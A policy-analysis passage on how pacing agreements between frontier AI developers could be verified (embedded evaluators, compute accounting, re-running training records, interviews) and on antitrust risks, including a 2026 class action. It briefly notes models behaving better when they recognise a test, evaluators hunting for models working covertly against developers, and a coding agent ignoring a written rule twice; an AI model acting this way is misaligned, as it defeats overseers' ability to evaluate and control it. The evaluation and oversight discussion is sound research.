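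Accidents by AI agents make this worse, because they can look like sabotage. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that it wasn't under deliberate attack if agents got into sensitive systems, as OpenAI's did in July. The incident channel could help if the government making the call already knew what its companies' models had done.

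## What would have to be verified, and how

Somebody has to find out what happened before a government can warn a rival about its companies' models or a company can respond to a broken promise. Where they should look depends on the promise. Suppose Alder makes five claims to Birch.

| Alder's claim | Evidence that would support it | Who holds the evidence | When Birch would learn of a breach if nobody checked |
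|---|---|---|---|
| Its next training run hasn't begun | Job schedules, power records and saved copies of model weights | Alder and any cloud supplier | Probably at release, months later |
| A finished run used no more than a stated amount of computing | The number of chips, how long they ran and a record of the training | Alder and any cloud supplier | Perhaps never, since better methods could also explain a stronger model |
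| It didn't use a new model to build the next one during a wait | A complete log of the model's use and the history of the next model's code | Alder | Perhaps never |
| Its model passed a biology test before release | The result, and proof that Alder released the model that was tested | The tester and Alder | Within weeks of release, if outsiders can repeat the test |
| It has stopped building hacking tests | Staff assignments, budgets and project files | Alder and its staff | When the new tests turn up, perhaps a year later |

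Alder holds most of this evidence itself, so Birch needs someone it trusts to see Alder's records and confirm that nothing is missing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides the task into four questions: whether the developer did the work it declared, whether that work complies with the rule, whether its known data centres did anything else, and whether it has undeclared data centres. A developer that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of these checks. If inspectors would catch a false training record 90% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, a sensible cheat would build the data centre, and the whole system would catch it only about 30% of the time.

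### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". Their job would include checking whether a company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents and examining how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison makes the AI arrangement look stronger than it is, because banks don't choose their supervisors.

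Anthropic's first announced partner for embedded evaluation was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, goes further. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors.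 Anthropic will generally try to share the architecture if the stakes are high enough. The METR team also keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can redact material in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. Those in the lowest of three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

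METR's study of Anthropic's speed of progress, published on 5 November, gives some idea of how redactions work in practice. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that one of the company's co-founders said the study was separate from the embedded programme and began well before it. METR interviewed staff and had what it called "unprecedented access to internal data". But Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing more detailed estimates, and Tech Trenches writes that the redactions covered most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its numbers.

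On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI will give them access to internal resources such as source code, training data and saved versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

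OpenAI's terms are stricter than those Anthropic gave METR. Apollo can't publish something it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they don't meet Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic. That seems right, because the assessors get the access a defined project requires, while an employee can also come across problems nobody assigned them to investigate. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, didn't mention the pledge.

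Google, Meta and xAI also signed the accord but do not appear to have announced anything similar. METR, which now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, is the closest thing the industry has to the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed. Neither company has asked METR to certify to the other that a training run hasn't started, though METR's access at Anthropic would probably be sufficient for that.

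### Test results and published scores

Alder's claim that its model passed a test is the easiest of its claims to check. Alder and Birch agree on the test and the pass mark. The tester records a hash of the model's weights, runs the test and signs the result. On release day, somebody checks that the released model has the same hash. If Alder has retrained the model after the test, the hashes won't match and the model needs a new test.

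Alder may not want to show the tester its weights, and the tester may not want Alder to see the questions. Confidential Computing, a security feature in some modern chips, can help with both. Each side sends encrypted material to a program that both have inspected, and the chip runs the program and releases only the agreed result. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. They doubt that current chips could withstand a determined attacker.

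Birch could know for certain that Alder's model passed a test and still not know whether the model is safe. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

Companies can publish their own measurements too. OpenAI released its perplexity scores "despite its competitive sensitivity", but Birch can't verify a score that only OpenAI can calculate. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed is better evidence because outsiders worked from internal records. But the estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed, so if Anthropic had promised to slow from 2 times to 1.5, this method probably couldn't show whether it had.

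### People who might talk

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94% (1 − 0.99²⁸⁷). For a team of 20, it would be about 18%.

In practice, employees' chances of reporting a violation aren't independent. A company that means to cheat will choose loyal people and tell as few as possible, and it will need fewer of them as AI does more of the research. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to make reporting more likely. Inspectors could show employees the company's claims in confidence, so that an engineer who reads "no capability team has used the new model" knows whether it is false. They could also meet staff regularly in person, accept anonymous reports and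 pay rewards.

Interviews can expose a breach that nobody intended to reveal. Inspectors ask several people the same narrow questions and look for answers that conflict. METR had some practice with interviews before it began working inside Anthropic. For its 2025 review of one of the company's risk reports, it used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

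Legal protection for whistleblowers is patchy. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of that law, but breaking an informal promise to Birch may not count as either.

### Counting the computing

An inspector can estimate the computing behind a training run in two ways and compare them. The first starts from the hardware. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and assume they average 40% of that speed during training. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform

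10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

The second starts from the model. Training a standard model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 400 billion weights and 13 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs

6 × 400 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

The two estimates agree. If Alder had declared a model that needed only 2 × 10²⁵, the inspector would ask what the chips had been used for during the remaining third of the time.

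Baker and colleagues would measure the hardware with off-chip sensors that record power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals, so the inspector doesn't have to rely on Alder's own figures. If the declared job seems unusually slow, or the chips draw more power than the job should need, Alder may be running something else.

These estimates are rough. If the true speed could be anywhere between 35% and 45% of the maximum, Alder could hide about an eighth of its computing. In a 100,000-chip cluster, that is 12,500 chips, more than enough for a serious training run.

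Sensors can also give some warning that a training run has started, since training and serving customers usually produce different patterns of power use. The difference is harder to see during reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that stage attempting tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. Baker and colleagues consider such coarse readings useful only as a supplement.

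More detailed methods are still only proposals. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data that passes between chips, so inspectors could compare it with the declared job. Tapping all of that traffic would require manufacturers to redesign equipment that is often proprietary or packaged with the chips. Alternatively, each chip could sign a record of what it ran. This relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken security features of this kind. Flaws in the hardware usually can't be repaired, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

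### Re-running part of a training record

Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check that a company trained a model as it claims. It works roughly like this:

1. Alder regularly saves the model's weights during training and keeps the data, code and settings that it used between one save and the next.
2. It records hashes of these files as it goes, so that it can't rewrite the history later.
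3. An inspector chooses some stretches of the run at random, loads the weights from the start of each and repeats the training.
4. The inspector compares the resulting weights with the ones Alder saved at the end of that stretch.

If the record has 1,000 stretches and Alder has faked 100 of them, repeating 30 at random gives the inspector about a 96% chance of finding at least one fake and takes about 3% of the computation used in the original run. If Alder has faked only 10, the inspector must repeat 100 for a 65% chance.

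The weights rarely match exactly, because tiny rounding differences build up when chips do the same sums in a different order. The inspector therefore has to allow some margin of error, and a forger can try to make a false record that stays within it. Researchers have developed further tests to catch such forgeries, but Baker and colleagues still list the problem as unsolved.

A genuine record also doesn't show that Alder trained nothing else. Shavit proposed that the chips themselves save occasional snapshots of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would then check a sample of chips for snapshots that match no declared run. If a secret run used 5% of Alder's chips and each of those held a snapshot, checking 60 chips at random would find at least one of them about 95% of the time.

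Someone has to do the re-running without being able to steal the model. Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster", where the inspector supplies and guards the chips while Alder controls everything that leaves the building. In the strictest version, the only information that leaves is a yes or no answer.

Baker and colleagues sort verification methods into six layers. Each could in principle check a whole agreement by itself, but some are much closer to ready than others.

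| Layer | What it would show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which jobs each chip ran | Basic features on sale, and a limited signed record built; complete records only proposed |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared job | Proposed, with some research funding |
| Outside sensors and re-running | Whether the training record is true and accounts for all the computing | Sensors exist and researchers have tested re-running; no complete system |
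| Whistleblower programmes | What insiders choose to report | Ready to set up; effectiveness unknown |
| Interviews | What insiders reveal, on purpose or not | In use by METR at Anthropic |
| National intelligence | What a government would rather hide | In use, though results rarely become public |

Nobody appears to be using the first three layers to check a promise between rival developers or states. As of early 2025, most of the technical problems on Baker and colleagues' list were getting little or no work.

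In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey from MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept that many of the ideal technical methods aren't feasible yet, but argue that closer access can often replace them. An inspector who can enter a data centre and read its job schedule has less need for monitoring technology built into the chips. The difficulty is political, since developers and governments have to let the inspector in.

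### Checking a 14-day wait

Anthropic's 14-day bar on using a new model for capability research is a good test case for verification through closer access. Researchers have mostly studied how to detect forbidden training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), for example, leaves to future work how to check what developers do with a finished model, including using it for AI research. An evaluator with employee-like access could still check compliance with the bar using fairly ordinary methods.

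1. **Fix the dates.** The evaluator gets a hash of the finished weights and checks the time of the last change against the cluster's job records. They also look for research use of earlier saved versions, because a team that used a nearly finished model the week before would defeat the purpose of the rule.
2. **Find the copies.** They list every server that can run the model or a version derived from it, and every account that can reach those servers.
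3. **Check that the log is complete.** If the servers were busy for 1,000 hours and the logged requests account for 900, Anthropic has 100 hours to explain.
4. **Read the log.** They search for accounts belonging to capability teams and for work on training code, then read a random sample of the rest.
5. **Follow the results.** They check whether anything the new model wrote went into the code or training data for the next one.
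6. **Ask people.** They interview capability researchers in private about which models they used.

If staff used the model in 200,000 sessions and 1,000 of them were forbidden research, reading 600 sessions at random would turn up at least one forbidden session about 95% of the time. If only 20 were forbidden, the chance would fall to about 6%, and a single session could produce the idea that matters. So the evaluator also needs the targeted searches and interviews.

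Anthropic could make verification easier by blocking capability teams' accounts from the new model until the 14 days were up. Tech Trenches, whose author watched a coding agent ignore a written rule twice, argues that rules are only requests unless software enforces them. The evaluator could then try to open the model from a capability team's account, confirm that the attempt fails, and check that nobody changed the settings. Most of the remaining work would be looking for ways around the block.

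The evaluator would still have to judge whether a model advances the frontier and which work is exempt as safety research. No one can log what a safety researcher learns from two weeks with a better model and mentions to a colleague. The evaluator could publish a list of the disputed cases and how it decided each one, so that Birch could at least see whether the exemption was growing.

METR's access at Anthropic is probably enough for all six steps, since none requires knowledge of the architecture. Anthropic has not announced that METR will do this check. As Tech Trenches points out, Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

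### Proving that nothing happened

Alder can show that it passed a test by producing one result for one model, and it has every reason to do so. Showing that it hasn't done something is harder, because Alder has to let Birch inspect every place where it might have happened, and Birch can always suspect that there is another place it hasn't seen.

How hard verification is depends on what Alder promised not to do. The 14-day bar covers one model, on servers the company can list. A large training run could be in more places, but it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. A promise to drop a line of work leaves much less to look for. Five people with a few chips could restart work on hacking tests and describe it as routine security work. The chip-based methods wouldn't detect this, because they are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Whistleblowers wouldn't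 help much either. If each of the five people has a 1% chance of reporting the work, the chance that anyone reports it is about 5%.

A promise to drop a line of work also has no end date, so somebody has to keep checking for as long as the agreement lasts. Non-duplication agreements are therefore harder to verify than most sequencing agreements. An agreement to hold back a small research project until January would be an exception, because work on the project would be just as hard to see.

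Alder and Birch could avoid much of the problem by checking what each delivers instead of what each has given up. If Alder promised biology tests by June, Birch can run them in June and see whether they work. Birch loses little if Alder secretly builds hacking tests too, since a second set might catch something the first missed. This won't work when the companies have divided up products or capability research, because there a secret second project directly hurts the other side.

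### What the checks would miss

Methods that measure computing use miss progress that needs little computing. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving roughly every eight months. At that rate, a fixed limit would allow the equivalent of eight times as much computing after two years, so the parties would have to keep lowering the limit or add tests of what the models can do. Baker and colleagues think verification could give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread, but they don't expect it to hold back any particular capability indefinitely.

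Hidden data centres are a problem mainly between states. Inspectors could track chips from the factory and check that random samples are where the owner claims. Chips already in use would be harder to trace. Satellites can spot a large building with heavy cooling, but not an underground or underwater site, or training spread over many small sites. Hiding a site also creates potential informants, such as staff at the few companies that know how to build an underwater data centre.

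Trade secrets limit how much anyone can inspect. Reuters reported earlier in October that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because the details that reveal a model's risks can also be valuable to competitors. An evaluator who works in several companies is also an attractive target for thieves. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and, in a separate incident, had probed its public systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. One extreme precaution, which Baker and colleagues credit to Harack and colleagues (2025) at Oxford's Martin School, is to physically isolate volunteer inspectors while they know a developer's secrets.

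Evaluators' independence is harder to secure with technology. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and one that embarrasses a company may not be invited back. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. It reported about $71 million in new funding commitments in August, so it could withstand losing a company's goodwill. Other evaluators have closer ties to the companies they evaluate. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire turned down, and he thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. An outside body that assigned evaluators and paid them from a fee charged to every developer would remove much of this problem.

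### Trusting a rival company or a rival state

If Alder and Birch are both American, Birch can rely on checks that have nothing to do with AI. Alder's cloud supplier has records of how many chips Alder rented. Alder's staff change jobs and talk. If Alder is a listed company, it risks lawsuits for misleading investors. Alder could still fake a training record, but its suppliers and accountants would have to join in or fail to notice. A trusted evaluator with good access and the right to report quickly would probably be enough to verify most promises between such companies.

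A state can do much more to hide a breach than a company can. Baker and colleagues design for a case in which the government, the chip designer, the manufacturer, the data-centre owner and the developer work together to fool the inspector. The state can also threaten would-be whistleblowers and keep them from leaving. An American government would have little reason to believe a Chinese evaluator's clean report on a Chinese company, or the other way round.

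States would want their own spies, inspectors from other countries, and equipment that both sides have taken apart and checked. Intelligence agencies don't need the other side's permission, but they may be unable to share what they find without exposing the source. A third country would then have to trust their findings without seeing the evidence. An international inspectorate would be easier for everyone to trust, though it would take longer to set up and would lack the agencies' reach.

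Companies might reasonably accept evidence that a state wouldn't. Birch loses a little time if it wrongly trusts Alder about a 14-day wait, but a government that wrongly trusts a rival about a year-long halt may not be able to catch up.

### How quickly a breach could come to light

METR's study of Anthropic's speed is the best available guide to how long an outside evaluator takes to publish a finding. It covered 12 August to 29 October and came out a week later, on 5 November, so something that happened on the first day took 12 weeks to become public. An evaluator who checked every week for one particular breach could be much faster.

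The estimates below assume that companies give evaluators good access and let them promptly tell the other parties about a breach. The estimates are rough judgements, since nobody has tested any of these arrangements on a company that was trying to cheat.

| Breach | Between companies with embedded evaluators | Between the United States and China, with today's methods |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model early | Same day | Same day |
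| Releasing a model without the agreed test | Before release if the evaluator has to sign off; otherwise days | Weeks, if outsiders can test the model |
| Starting a large training run early | One to four weeks | Months, perhaps not until release |
| Using more computing than agreed | One to three months | Many months, if at all |
| Using a new model during a wait | Two to eight weeks | Perhaps never |
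| Resuming work in a field it gave up | Six months or more | Perhaps never |

In the earlier example with fairly impatient companies, restraint could survive a lag of six months, or three if the contest might end at any time. Evaluators could plausibly meet even the shorter limit for most sequencing agreements between American companies. They probably couldn't meet it for a promise to give up a field of work, because the time needed to rebuild also counts against the limit. Between the United States and China, only agreements about releases, and perhaps about tests before them, seem possible to check quickly enough today.

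The company figures assume that an evaluator can promptly tell a company about its rival's breach, a right that evaluators don't clearly have yet. METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, but a full report takes time to write and redact. Alder and Birch could agree that their evaluator will send both of them a one-line notice within 48 hours of confirming a breach and provide the evidence later. The notice would reveal almost nothing about Alder's technology, and it could save Birch several weeks.

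## Competition law and the legal routes to a binding agreement

Under competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, an understanding between rivals can be illegal even if no court would enforce it. Alder and Birch might therefore have to pay damages for keeping their agreement, even though neither could have sued the other for breaking it. A notice to both that one had broken the agreement would also be evidence, in an American court, that they had made it.

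### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. That could cover almost any business deal, so the Supreme Court has long applied it only to unreasonable restraints. The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases, and a criminal conviction can cost a company $100 million and send an executive to prison for up to ten years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and customers can also sue, and customers who win collect three times their losses.

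A court can find that rivals conspired even if they signed nothing and never spoke to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema operator wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and demanded that they set minimum ticket prices at cheaper cinemas. There was no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the demand. The Supreme Court still found a conspiracy, because each distributor knew that the plan involved all of them and went along with it.

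Similar behavior alone doesn't prove an agreement. If Alder delays a model because it fears an accident, and Birch sees this and decides that it can wait too, each has made its own choice. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court threw out the complaint because separate decisions could explain the facts it alleged just as well.

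Plaintiffs therefore look for further evidence, such as conduct that would have hurt each company unless its rivals did the same. A slowdown fits that description well. More than 1,200 AI employees have said publicly that no company can slow down alone, so if several slow down together, a court may ask how each knew that the others would.

The Justice Department takes a broad view of agreement in cases about information sharing. It has argued that rivals act together when they show that they accept an invitation to do so, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The FTC can also act against an invitation that nobody accepts. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers. The company's chief executive had used a call with stock analysts to offer its only rival an end to their price war.

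### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, which means courts will not consider any justification for them. These include fixing prices, rigging bids, dividing up markets and restricting output.

In a joint pause, Alder and Birch would agree to limit what they develop and sell, so a court could well class it as an output restriction. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks the form of the agreement would matter a great deal. A court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

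A release order may be riskier still. If Alder releases in March and Birch waits until May, each gets a period without competition from the other's new model. This arrangement resembles a common form of bid rigging in which builders take turns winning contracts. A rule that neither company releases a model until it passes a safety test would be easier to defend, because each company's release date would depend on its own model.

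An agreement to divide research is a market allocation if it also divides customers. Felstead's example is two labs that avoid duplication by having one build for businesses and the other for consumers. The legal risk is much lower if Alder builds the biology tests and Birch the hacking tests, since neither sells the tests and their products still compete. An agreement that Alder will abandon coding models carries a risk between these two. Alder may not have such a product on sale yet, but customers lose a future competitor.

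OpenAI's Charter raises a similar problem. Felstead argues that if OpenAI only stopped competing with a rival project, it would be acting alone. But the Charter also promises to assist the rival. The rival would presumably have to consent to this, and the two might then have an illegal agreement to restrict output.

### Why an effective pause is legally risky

A purely voluntary pause carries little risk under Section 1, but, as Anthropic accepts, one company stopping alone would achieve little. Felstead argues that for a joint pause to work, the companies would have to commit themselves, notify each other of failed tests, verify that everyone had stopped, and impose consequences on anyone who hadn't. A plaintiff could use each of these to show that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

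This is right about proof, but an agreement that can be proved isn't always illegal. If the court applied the rule of reason, Alder and Birch would be better off with a written pause that had a narrow trigger, an independent judge and an end date, because they could show that it went no further than necessary. If the court treated the pause as automatically illegal, the same document would help only the plaintiff. Alder and Birch would probably learn which test applied only after somebody sued them.

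Even a company that expects to win may not want to spend years in court. Suppose 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a jury decides that a joint slowdown made the service worth 5% less for a year. Their losses would be $240 million, which the law triples to $720 million. Each member of a conspiracy is liable for the whole sum, so Alder could have to pay for the losses of Birch's customers too.

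### The safety defence

The most difficult precedent for AI companies to overcome is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe work and endanger the public.

The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, defendants can argue that a restraint helps competition, but not that competition is bad for their industry. The court also refused to make an exception for dangerous products, which it said would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". Congress, rather than the competitors themselves, can decide that competition in an industry is too dangerous.

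Felstead suggests that frontier AI may be different because its risks could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. The difference is partly one of scale, since a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer. The court had also considered public safety when it ruled against the society.

A better argument would be that customers want properly tested AI models, and that no company can take the time to test them properly while its rivals rush. Because this is a claim about product quality, it might justify a short delay after a failed test. It would probably not justify a general slowdown, because the case for one rests on the idea that the race itself is too dangerous.

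### Two cases against carmakers

The closest American precedent is a lawsuit the Justice Department filed in January 1969 against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The department alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to avoid competing to develop and install devices that reduce pollution from cars.

The alleged scheme combined non-duplication with sequencing. The companies shared their research and, from 1955, let one another use their patents on the devices royalty-free. According to the complaint, they also agreed that none of them would install a device before a date acceptable to all. The government listed several delays. In 1961, the companies allegedly decided to put off nationwide installation of a device that captured crankcase fumes, moving it from the 1962 model year to 1963. In 1964, they allegedly agreed to tell California that they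 couldn't fit exhaust controls until the 1967 models. California then approved devices made by independent suppliers, and the carmakers fitted their own to the 1966 models.

The companies denied the charges and said that their joint programme had helped fight smog. They settled that autumn without a trial, a fine or an admission of guilt. The settlement prohibited them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls, required them to license the relevant patents without royalties, and limited their exchange of confidential research. Los Angeles County and other public bodies wanted a trial and objected to the settlement, but the court approved it. Several states and cities later sued to make the companies fit pollution-control devices to older cars, but lost.

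The European case is more recent and ended with large fines. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (including Audi and Porsche) held regular technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust. Their system sprayed a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. A car with a bigger AdBlue tank could clean its exhaust more thoroughly or go longer between refills. From June 2009 to October 2014, the companies coordinated the sizes of the tanks and how far cars could drive before a refill, so each knew that the others wouldn't try to clean exhaust much better than the law required.

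In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel for restricting technical development without any price fixing or division of markets, and it reduced the fines for that reason. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the tanks and joint work on software to control the dose.

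Both cases show that an agreement to hold back a technology can be illegal even if nobody discusses prices. But the carmakers held back technology that made their products less harmful, while Alder and Birch would hold back technology they think is dangerous. That difference should help them with the public and perhaps with a judge. It is not clear-cut, though, because a carmaker could also say that it was delaying a device until it had tested it properly. The 1969 case ended before any court decided whether such an agreement was automatically illegal.

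Under the Commission's distinction, AI companies could share a test, just as the carmakers could share a filler neck design, provided each remained free to set a stricter standard than the others.

### The class action against four AI companies

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay and his rivals' supportive posts, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in San Francisco. The users live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent every paying subscriber in the country.

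The plaintiffs claim that the companies violated the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow down, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) explains their theory that the essay was an offer and the posts were a public acceptance. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between the most powerful technology companies, but the plaintiffs don't object to the defendants asking for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption.

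The companies' most obvious defence is that they never agreed to anything, since the posts set no limits and Anthropic released a new model four days after the suit. The users would also struggle to prove a loss while the products they paid for were improving. Finally, the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961, and Amodei asked for government help in his essay.

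Some evidence does support the plaintiffs. Altman wrote that OpenAI didn't need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to start work. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Neither statement proves a deal to slow down, and the claim looks weak on the public record. But if the case proceeds, the plaintiffs' lawyers could demand the companies' messages about those talks, and the claim would become much stronger if the messages mentioned training schedules or release dates.

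SpaceXAI tried to leave the case by invoking arbitration, in which a private arbitrator settles a dispute instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let the company separate itself from the others. The ruling kept SpaceXAI in the case but didn't decide whether any of the four had broken the law, and that question was still open as of 19 November, according to Legal 500.

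### What the Justice Department and the FTC have said

In 2000, the US Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice issued joint guidelines on when rivals could work together. The agencies said they would not challenge most collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, or research projects that faced at least three independent rivals of similar ability. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them, partly because the text didn't address AI. Felstead doubts that these exemptions would help frontier AI developers anyway, because there are so few of them.

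In February 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for a safe harbour for joint work on AI safety and security. It also quoted the former FTC lawyer Alden Abbott, who would give no such protection to "naked agreements" on output. Even supporters of more cooperation may therefore oppose legal protection for a joint slowdown.

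In April, Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted the United States to be an AI "giant" without letting companies break the rules on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

Both agencies reacted coolly to the industry's requests that autumn. Amodei's essay had asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had already said, as his personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption.

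Stanley Woodward, who now runs the antitrust division, was friendlier, though he suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, he told the frontier companies that "they would get a meeting" if they had a concern. The same article says the department was reportedly considering updated guidance.

Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, also thinks real safety work needs no exemption. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, takes a similar view in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. But his firm considers the rule of reason a fragile defence for an agreement to slow innovation, according to Legal 500.

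The companies' lawyers have been more cautious than the officials. The Frontier Model Forum's Chris Meserole testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The Forum has an interest in looser rules, and rivalry surely explains some of the silence. But the caution has some basis, because a friendly statement from Woodward would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing.

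### Routes to a binding agreement

Making an agreement lawful doesn't make it binding, and several of the routes below do only one of the two.

| Route | Who enforces it | What someone must verify | Whom it leaves out | Protection from antitrust claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contracts with one auditor | The auditor, then the courts | Test results, and that each company has stopped | Developers that don't sign | Little |
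| Money held as a bond | Whoever holds the money | That a breach has happened | Developers that can't or won't pay in | None by itself |
| Agency review letter | Nobody | That the companies described their plan accurately | Companies outside the plan | Only from that agency, and only for now |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The partners, under their contract | That the work is joint research | Companies outside the venture | Rule of reason, and no triple damages |
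| Defense Production Act agreement | A government sponsor supervises; members can leave | That members keep to the approved plan | Companies that decline, and probably all Chinese ones | A defence in court |
| Exemption | The parties, if they also sign a contract | Good faith and a genuine safety purpose | Companies that don't join | Strong, if they meet the conditions |
| Statute | A government agency and the courts | Compliance, using official powers to demand records | Developers beyond the country's reach | Complete for what the law requires |

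**Separate contracts.** Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor would sign separate contracts with Alder and Birch, which would not sign one with each other. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend than a direct agreement, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave it no discretion. But Alder would still have to cut its output if Birch's model failed a test, and courts can find a conspiracy even when the companies have only signed separate contracts. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among five book publishers, although each publisher had a separate contract with Apple. If Alder's contract covered only Alder's own failures, most of the legal risk would disappear, but the contracts would no longer coordinate the two developers.

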